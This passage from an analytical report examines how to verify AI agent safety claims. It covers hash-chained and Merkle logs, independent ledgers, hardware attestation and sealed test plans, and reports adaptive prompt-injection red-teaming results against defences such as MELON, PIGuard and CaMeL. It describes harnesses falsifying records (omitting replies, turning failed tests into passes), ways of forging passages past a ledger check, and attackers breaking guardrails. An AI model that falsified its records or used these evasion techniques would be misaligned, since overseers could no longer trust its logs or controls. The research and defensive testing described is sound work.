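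The seller can still rewrite anything added since the last checkpoint, so frequent checkpoints leave less of the log exposed. For an agent producing one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events would leave at most 100 seconds of the log open to rewriting. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of placing checkpoints on a public blockchain. Covering 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

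Checkpoints can also expose a seller who keeps two versions of a log and shows each to a different customer. Both versions can be valid chains, so examining one alone doesn't reveal that the other exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks. Checking the chain alone detected none of them, while comparing it with the outside checkpoints detected all ten. Crosby and Wallach note in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that auditors who hold different checkpoints have to compare them, and that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

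A Merkle tree lets an auditor make these checks without reading the whole log. It combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For three entries with hashes *a*, *b* and *c*, the software combines *a* and *b* into *d*, then combines *d* and *c* into the root, which goes into the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the seller supplies the entry, *a* and *c*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *b*, combines *a* and *b* to get *d*, then combines *d* and *c* and compares the result with the root. The seller doesn't have to disclose what the other entries contain.

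A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Together, these proofs stop a seller from relying on the log's length to hide a swapped entry or a second version. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's proof that it contains a particular event took about 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for an ordinary hash chain.

A Merkle tree adds nothing if only the owner has the root hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Merkle-tree log for agents on personal computers and acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could alter the stored records and rebuild the tree.

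### From an unaltered log to a safe agent

A buyer can use an outside checkpoint to verify that a log has not changed since the checkpoint was made. To support a safety claim, a log of blocked attacks must also be complete, its entries must be true, and the claim must follow from them. Each of these conditions can fail even when all the earlier ones are met.

| What holds | What fails | Example |
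|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Completeness | Nobody has altered the gateway's log, but the agent's code also opened a network connection that never passed through the gateway |
| Integrity and completeness | Truth of the entries | The log has an entry for every action, but a software fault let one command run after the gateway had recorded it as "blocked" |
| Integrity, completeness and truth of the entries | Truth of the safety claim | The log accurately records 48 blocked attacks, but the model would have refused to carry out any of them without the guardrail |

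A hash chain, signature or checkpoint protects only integrity. It fixes whatever the log contained at the time, including its gaps and errors.

### Why a seller's own records can't settle the matter

Zhao and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how an intact log can be incomplete. In it, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to people. The firm claims that in March a person approved every email with an attachment before the agent sent it outside the firm. The firm's policy requires each approval to name the recipient and identify the attachment by its hash.

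The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server run by another team records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. But it lists only three emails, while the gateway's log lists four, all from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no approval for the email, but the policy covers only emails sent by the agent. The verdict is therefore "undecidable" until another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it. Without the gateway's log, an auditor would not have known the email existed.

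Zhao and colleagues also prove a general result for a model in which the audited party can leave actions out of its own records, but independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them. A rule for judging claims is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

*Same-records lemma.* If two possible histories would leave exactly the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

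*Proof.* The rule uses only the records, so it gives the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history where it is true, so the only remaining verdict is "undecidable".

A sound rule that reads only the audited party's records can never return "supported". In any history where the firm's claim is true, adding one unapproved email that the agent leaves out of its log would make the claim false without changing the records. By the lemma, the verdict must therefore be "undecidable".

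Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the party's own entries don't change this. The missing email appears in neither the log nor the checkpoint, so both pass verification in either history, even if an outsider holds the checkpoint.

A signed log of 48 blocked attacks can't rule out another twelve that got through, because the signature doesn't show that the log includes every test run.

One violation can be enough to contradict a claim. In another part of the constructed case, the agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The gateway's log shows the delivery, and the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period and contains no approval. The click does not count as approval under the policy, and only the agent's own interface recorded it. Every history that fits these records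 includes a violation, so the claim is false no matter what other records are missing.

This second result requires the assumption that the audited party never records an action it did not take. Few firms would invent evidence against themselves, but a faulty harness could log an email that it never sent. An independent record of the delivery guards against this. The corollary about support doesn't need the assumption, because its proof requires only omissions.

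A verdict of "supported" requires an independent record, but the record may not be enough. The gateway's log shows every email only if the agent cannot send email any other way.

### What happens when the harness writes a false record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem on working agents. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept such a record. Three had an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and the other thirteen had no append-only log.

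A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators checked other parts of the survey but not this one. The survey also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Next, the researchers gave the coding agent aider a hash chain and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. This was to be expected, because the harness calculated the hashes from the false entries.

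Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the original reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, it rejected and omitted replies for this or one other reason, but the resulting records looked complete.

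The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. An auditor cannot tell from a record alone whether it is one of the misleading ones.

### How well readers detect changes

An attentive reader might notice that an altered record doesn't make sense. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records from five harnesses and removed, rewrote or added one passage in each copy. They gave the originals and altered copies to three language models and a panel of people, who saw each record without its counterpart.

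| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most changes, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records. If one record in ten had been altered, about 18% of Gemini's warnings would be correct, compared with about 52% of Sonnet 5's.

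The researchers made the changes deliberately subtle, revising their method until a strong model could no longer tell an altered copy from its original when shown both side by side. Readers might therefore do better against careless tampering. More capable models may also notice more inconsistencies, but no reader can notice an omission that leaves the record consistent. When the researchers asked Sonnet 5 directly about the aider records, it judged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

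The models were much better at understanding what had happened in a run. Given the record, they correctly identified the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. They also overestimated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A confident and correct explanation of a run is therefore poor evidence that the record is sound.

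### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party or component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points that a harness can't avoid. One part logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this record, which they call a ledger.

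A program then compared the two records in both directions. It treated text found only in the ledger as an omission, and text found only in the harness's record as an addition or a rewrite. The program followed short rules for dividing each record into passages and for ignoring certain text, such as messages that the harness itself legitimately writes.

In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed all the rules before doing 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact left those calls out.

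If the 84 records were a random sample, the zero-failure bound would put the false-alarm rate below about 3.5%. But they came from only three harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes, so the rate could be higher for a long-running agent that handles email or payments.

Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by giving a language model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add false passages that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had occurred. A stricter version allowed each genuine sentence to count only once, and after a one-line repair it stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, which the original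 rules had not flagged.

A harness could also deceive the model. In one experiment, modified software changed the output of a failed test to a pass before the model or the record received it, so the false result appeared in the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The other part of the ledger had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. This exposed the deception in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change. However, an exit code shows little about what a program's output contained.

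### Who should be the second writer

The experiment assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In a seller's demonstration, the seller might run both the harness and the ledger, and could falsify both. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against copies kept by the model provider, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. A buyer could ask for a similar check, but the provider's copies cover only traffic with the model, not what the agent did to files or databases.

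*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that auditors publish a grade for their independence on three measures: whom they work for, what model and system they rely on, and where their evidence comes from. An auditing agent built on the same model as the agent it checks is likely to share its blind spots, so the paper treats their agreement as one opinion. It calls an audit based on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". These conclusions come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of real audits.

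The service that receives an agent's request is often well placed to be the second writer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a scheme called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt for each request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. For a shop's refund agent, the service could be the payment company. Neither the agent nor the shop could forge a receipt without the payment company's key.

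A set of receipts can be incomplete too. An agent that acts through a service outside the scheme leaves no receipt, and a service could collude with the agent's operator. The public log might also return only ten valid receipts when an owner has twenty. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several independent logs or downloading a whole log to search it. Creating a receipt takes the service less than half a millisecond. But services have little reason to take part, and as of May 2026 none had adopted the scheme.

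### Proving which guardrail ran

A buyer may also want to know whether the guardrail that a seller advertises is the one that is running. Hardware attestation can help with this. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can produce a signed statement about the program inside it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud service. It works as follows:

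1. The developer publishes a program that contains the guardrail and loads it into the protected area.
2. The system measures the program by computing a hash of its code.
3. The developer loads the agent, which stays private and is not part of the measurement. The guardrail program handles the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. When the agent responds, the system signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the response, usually together with the user's request.
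5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the published code and compares it with the one in the document. The user also checks the signature and the hash of the response.

The researchers changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The user's checks detected every change. Running inside the protected area made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing the signed document took another tenth of a second. The computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the protected area needs a lot of memory.

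The proof covers less than a user might assume. In one experiment, the guardrail relied on Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that ran on an outside service. The measurement covered the code that called the classifier but not the classifier itself, so users had to trust that service, and they also had to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. In the version built for chat, the signed document left out the user's question, so it could prove that a reply had passed through the guardrail but not which question the reply answered.

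A guardrail can also run exactly as advertised and still work badly. On a set of toxic and harmless chat messages, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe cases (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of its warnings were false alarms (a precision of 0.59). The system could have produced a valid proof for every case the guardrail missed.

Jin and colleagues warn that their method "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Users need the guardrail's code to check the measurement, so a dishonest developer can study the same code and practise getting past it. For example, a financial news agent could present a valid proof alongside misleading advice. A flaw in the published program might also let the private agent bypass the guardrail from inside the protected area. The researchers suggest restricting the agent to text instructions that can't run as code.

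Attestation might eventually help make logs more complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose attesting the gateway through which an agent's tool calls pass. An auditor could then verify that the gateway was running the published logging code, rather than take the operator's word for it. They have not built this, and actions that avoid the gateway would still go unlogged.

### What seals are good for

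Hash chains and signatures are still useful, and many agents lack even these. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. An attacker who took control of such an agent could remove the evidence afterwards. With a sealed log and an outside checkpoint, the attacker could still falsify new entries, but an auditor would detect any change to entries made before the checkpoint. That may be most of what a company needs when it is investigating an incident in its own systems and has no reason to deceive itself.

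Seals also make it easier to hold a seller responsible. A seller who has signed a log can't later deny having issued it, unless someone else could have used the key. If the gateway's record contradicts the log, the buyer can point to a specific false statement. Two conflicting versions signed by the same seller are themselves evidence of misconduct. A seller can still sign a false log, but doing so is riskier than issuing an unsigned one.

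Sealing the test plan before the run can be even more useful. The plan would list the attacks, the version of the guardrail, the number of runs and the rules for scoring. The seller would add a long random value to the plan, so that nobody could guess its contents from the hash, and give a hash of the whole text to the buyer or a timestamping service. The attacks would stay secret until after the run, when the seller would reveal the plan and report a result for every attack in it. If the seller left out twelve failures, the buyer could see that twelve results were missing.

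Hearsay shows how much it can matter whether researchers set their rules before or after reading the records. In one test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. It flagged only one after they added more exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records. The new exemptions may have been reasonable, but the test could no longer give an unbiased false-alarm rate, so the researchers fixed every rule before the 84 later runs. They also registered 59 predictions for their later experiments and reported both the 45 that came true and the ones that did not.

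A seller can still get around a sealed plan. The seller could seal several plans and reveal only the one that went well, although a public register of plans would expose this. It is harder to stop a seller from running 60 attacks in private, choosing the 48 that the guardrail blocks, and sealing a plan that contains only those. To prevent that, someone other than the seller has to choose at least some of the attacks after the seller has fixed the version under test.

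## What adversarial red-teaming shows

Red-teaming gives the seller less control over which attacks are tried, and red-teamers can revise an attack that fails. A good result against them is therefore stronger evidence than passing every test in a scripted suite. The result still depends on who attacked and under what conditions, and the same guardrail can stop every attack in one test and fewer than a third in another.

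### The conditions behind a score

Readers need to know six conditions to interpret a red-team result:

- the attackers' goal, including how the testers decide that an attack has succeeded;
- their knowledge of the agent, the guardrail and the user's task;
- their access, meaning where they can place text and what they can observe after each attempt;
- their budget of attempts, time and money;
- their freedom to adapt, meaning whether they can change an attack in response to what happened;
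- the stopping rule, such as the first success or a fixed number of attempts.

A small change in what counts as a successful attack can halve the measured success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep that action out of its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts met both requirements.

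Measured success rates also depend on the scoring method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) deals with jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content its developer forbids. Simply repeating the same requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when another model judged the answers.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of how information about a guardrail helps an attacker. The guardrail, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute request and treats it as a sign of injection if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. An automated attacker with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against an agent using Llama 3.3 70B. With full access to MELON's paper and code, the attacker succeeded 95% of the time.

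*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "adaptive" is used in two senses. Machine-learning researchers often use it for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who revise their attacks after each response. An attacker can fit either definition without fitting the other, so a seller who reports "adaptive testing" should say which kind.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attacker's budget and when testing stops. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a defence that puts security rules at both ends of the prompt, using an automated attacker that made ten attempts per round. The worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 25 rounds, and 0.95 by round 277.

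The results for PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, show the combined effect. Both teams in the table used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents, and the same static attack.

| Test | Agent's model | What the attacker learned | Budget | Static success | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number of successes | 6 rounds | 0% | 4.6% |
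| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Number of successes | 6 rounds | 0% | 28.0% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | Agent's output, PIGuard's verdict and confidence | Up to 800 queries | 0% | 49% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent's output, PIGuard's verdict and confidence | Up to 800 queries | 0% | 71% |

The agent's model changes along with the attacker, so the table can't show how much of the increase came from the larger budget. It does show that PIGuard's attack success rate depends on the test setup.

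Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare guardrails fairly. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same tasks and fixed attacks, because a comparison means little if one defence faced a stronger attack than another. Adaptive attackers produce different attacks for each defence, so testers have to keep the attackers' budget, knowledge and access the same instead.

### Twelve published defences, retested

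In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a study testing twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Some of the defences reword the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, some filter text with a classifier, and some, like MELON, rely on a hidden check. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

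The team used three automated methods and a human competition. All follow the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the most promising attempts. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked successful attacks by hand to rule out any that merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that reword the prompt, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded less often against PIGuard, at 71%, than against the other classifiers, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that an agent using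 Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The highest rates come from the less resistant models. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every static attack, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Some defences did help on this model. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate to 47%, while the PromptGuard classifier left it at 75%. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would also produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

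More than 500 people took part in the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Together they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

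Success rates averaged over all attempts are also a poor way to compare guardrails. In one of the competition's scenarios, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PromptGuard, but only 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is a classifier that removes suspicious text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The averages also depend on who took part, how skilled they were and how often they resubmitted similar attacks.

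The study doesn't show that every guardrail fails, because it didn't test designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted text. The researchers left these designs out because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit a limited range of tasks.

### Automated attackers in 2026

Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to test CaMeL and three other defences that restrict the agent's actions, along with six that reword prompts or filter text. They wanted a test that other researchers could repeat cheaply. In each of six rounds, a language model examines a ranked list of earlier attacks, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. The only feedback it receives is how many times each attack succeeded. It isn't told which guardrail is present or what the user asked for.

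Even this limited attacker found weaknesses that the static attack missed. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against another, ProtectAI. The static attack's 0.3% success rate against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 is therefore weak evidence of how that agent would respond to better attacks.

The attack's success also depended on how much the user left the agent to decide. When the request specified the action and all its details, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document required, the rate was 54.2%. A seller who tests only precise requests would get a better score than one who tests the vague requests that people often make.

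The defences that restrict actions did better against the adaptive attacks. Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those the user's request needs, allowed 7.7% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT, which uses a similar approach, allowed 6.4%, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE, which tracks where information came from, also did well and reduced task completion by no more than seven percentage points. Several of AutoDojo's developers also developed ROPE, so an outside test would be useful.

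An adaptive attack can be weaker than a static one. AutoDojo sometimes succeeded less often than the static attack, mainly against weak defences, because its rules require each new attack to differ from all the examples it started with. Testers should run both and report the higher success rate.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried six adaptive attacks on seven defences and an undefended agent, then averaged the highest success rate against each. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

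These figures may overstate the effect of adaptation. The team tested static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, tested adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. That selection would raise the success rate even if the attacker never adapted. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects.

Deep and colleagues ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of a chatbot with three secrets in its standing instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the chatbot and the attacker. One configuration had no defence. Five others each used a single defence, either instructions to the model or screening of the user's input, and all five eventually leaked the secrets, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277.

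The researchers reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations with an output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. They ran each configuration three times, for 500 rounds per run. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000, so the reported figure may be for each configuration separately.

The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact matches. The filter removed almost exactly what the scoring program would have counted, so a perfect score was nearly guaranteed if the software worked. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in altered form, both could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

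The ninth configuration combined all the defences except the output filter. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.10. Each secret adds 0.30 to the score, so this configuration, too, never leaked a complete secret. It failed only under the stricter definition of a leak, which counted fragments of the instructions and the chatbot's name.

The study also compared three models with no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But the attacker in each test was a copy of the model under attack, so Claude may have been better at resisting, worse at attacking, or both.

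### Large public competitions

Public competitions attract people with different skills and ideas, and can collect far more attacks than a small research team could. Gray Swan held two such competitions for AI agents in 2025.

| Competition | Dates | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | 62,000 |
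| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Three weeks in late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

In the first competition, attackers targeted 44 kinds of harmful behaviour for a share of $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the event. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results. The counts for this competition come from Gray Swan (2025), except the number of participants, which comes from Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*.

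About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, but this number is a poor guide to any particular agent. In the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even for Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. From the same 12,000 attempts, a seller could cite the 0.5% to present the model as almost immune, and a critic could cite the 35% to present it as easy to break.

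The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a less resistant open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A scripted suite made of attacks that worked on weak models can therefore make a strong agent look safer than it is.

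Many successful attacks can also come from only a few ideas. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, further rounds took place in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, which are closer to what customers buy than simulated agents are. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes.

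### From one attempt to many

Even an attack that rarely works can be a serious risk if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The expression (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. For an attack that works once in a thousand attempts (*p* = 0.1%), the results are:

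| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An agent that reads thousands of emails a day could receive this many attempts quickly. But real attempts are not independent, and some of the reasons raise the answer while others lower it.

Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work in half of an agent's scenarios and work 0.2% of the time in the other half, for an average of 0.1%. With 1,000 attempts in each scenario, attackers would succeed in about 86% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or 43% overall. Applying the 0.1% average to every scenario predicts 63%. When the true rates differ, using the average always overestimates how many scenarios attackers will break.

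The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect. If attackers had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the gap may be due to attackers concentrating on certain scenarios, but the model was probably also much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

Researchers can allow for such differences by treating *p* as variable. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to describe how the probability of a successful jailbreak varies from one harmful request to another. The risk over many attempts then depends on the shape of the curve as well as its average. Fitting the curve requires test results for each request or scenario, not just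 an overall success rate.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts. The defences that eventually broke in the tests by Deep and colleagues usually showed little sign of weakening for a long time, then failed suddenly. Two of them lasted more than 240 rounds. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds could have reported 2,000 attacks without a serious leak, and a calculation based on those attacks would have missed the attacker's improvement.

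Automated attackers can also waste many of their attempts on repetition. For *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues used two attack programs to generate training examples for the same model. One program succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and the other on 33.39%. After training on the more successful program's attacks, the model could still be hijacked in up to 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% after training on the other's. The researchers attribute this partly to programs repeating the same strategy in new words.

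The rates in this comparison come from small numbers, 19 and 11 successes in 40 cases chosen as known weak spots (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The program with more successful attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the team tried. This is enough reason for a buyer to ask how many different kinds of attack a large total includes.

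Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, propose reporting the share of attack techniques that succeeded at least once, alongside the usual success rate. Their program measures this share by working through a published list of techniques. They cite a case in which a broad search missed a weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one family of techniques. The general attacker could have used that family too, but had not explored it thoroughly.

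### What a failed campaign supports

When red-teamers fail, the result directly shows that the system resisted these attackers, with this knowledge and access, up to this budget. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failure is more informative if the same attackers have succeeded elsewhere under similar conditions, because this rules out general incompetence as the explanation. Deep and colleagues' attacker broke the undefended chatbot and five defences, so general weakness doesn't explain its failure against the output filter.

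The zero-failure bound for 15,000 clean attacks is 0.02%. It applies to attacks that this Gemini-powered program would write against this chatbot, with success defined by exact matches. It does not cover human attackers, later attack programs, conversations that build up over several messages, or agents that use tools.

Even for that narrow population, the bound assumes that the 15,000 attacks were independent, but the attacker built each round on the results of earlier ones. The runs are closer to independent, and each configuration had three. Three runs without a leak give an upper bound of 63% on the chance that another run of 500 rounds would produce one. The true chance is probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the filter's code rather than the runs. The code is simple and blocks the exact text that the scorer counts.

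A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not how often other attackers would find it. Dziemian and colleagues found that some successful attacks failed when rerun on the same model, so repeating an attack helps distinguish a reliable method from a lucky attempt.

### Cost, ordinary risk and ageing results

A seller might object that red-teaming has no natural end, since critics can always demand more attempts. This is a good reason to agree on the budget and stopping rule in advance. The seller can then make a limited claim, such as "these attackers found no way through in 800 attempts", and the buyer can decide whether a real attacker would put in more effort.

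Testers can also report how much effort a successful attack took. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search needed a median of 13 queries to break an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PIGuard, it needed 46 in the cases where it succeeded. That is a measurable improvement, but 46 queries are a small obstacle for an automated attacker. An attacker who can reuse an attack on other customers also needs to find it only once.

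Another objection is that red-teamers have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues say their rates are an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world. Damianakis and Psounis likewise warn that their results do not estimate everyday risk.

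The objection is correct about expected losses from ordinary attacks, but an agent that can move money may attract someone willing to study the system and keep trying. AutoDojo's attacker had fewer advantages than the competition's participants but still got past PIGuard in 28% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. The competition's rate is also not an upper bound for attackers who can interact with the agent over several turns.

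Results also go out of date quickly. Most of the models in these studies have newer successors, and some of those are more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. A 90% success rate from 2025 may therefore not apply to a current agent.

Ma and colleagues expect AutoDojo to become more effective as the language model that writes its attacks becomes more capable, so a guardrail could become easier to break without any change to its own code. A confirmed break still shows that the tested version was vulnerable, but a failed campaign becomes weaker evidence that a guardrail is secure as new attack methods appear. Regular competitions with new scenarios help keep the evidence current, as does rerunning an adaptive test with the latest attacking model.

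## What formal verification shows

A formal proof, unlike a red-team campaign, covers every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of. Its value depends on how well the model used in the proof matches the real system.

### A guardrail for one folder

Suppose an agent has a single tool, which reads files, and may use it only on files in a folder called /work. A mathematical model of this system needs three parts:

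- The state is the list of paths that the guardrail has let the agent read. It starts empty.
- The only action is read(*p*), where *p* can be any path.
- If *p* begins with "/work/", the guardrail performs the read and adds *p* to the list. Otherwise it refuses, and the list stays the same.

The specification is that every path in the list begins with "/work/". Testing can't establish this, because the agent could issue infinitely many sequences of reads. A proof by induction can, in two steps:

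1. At the start the list is empty, so no path in it breaks the property.
2. Suppose the property holds after *k* actions and the agent then issues read(*p*). If *p* begins with "/work/", the guardrail adds a path that satisfies the property. If it doesn't, the list stays the same. The property therefore holds after *k* + 1 actions.

The property holds after any number of actions, whoever chooses them. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's training or intentions, so it also applies to an agent that an attacker has taken over.

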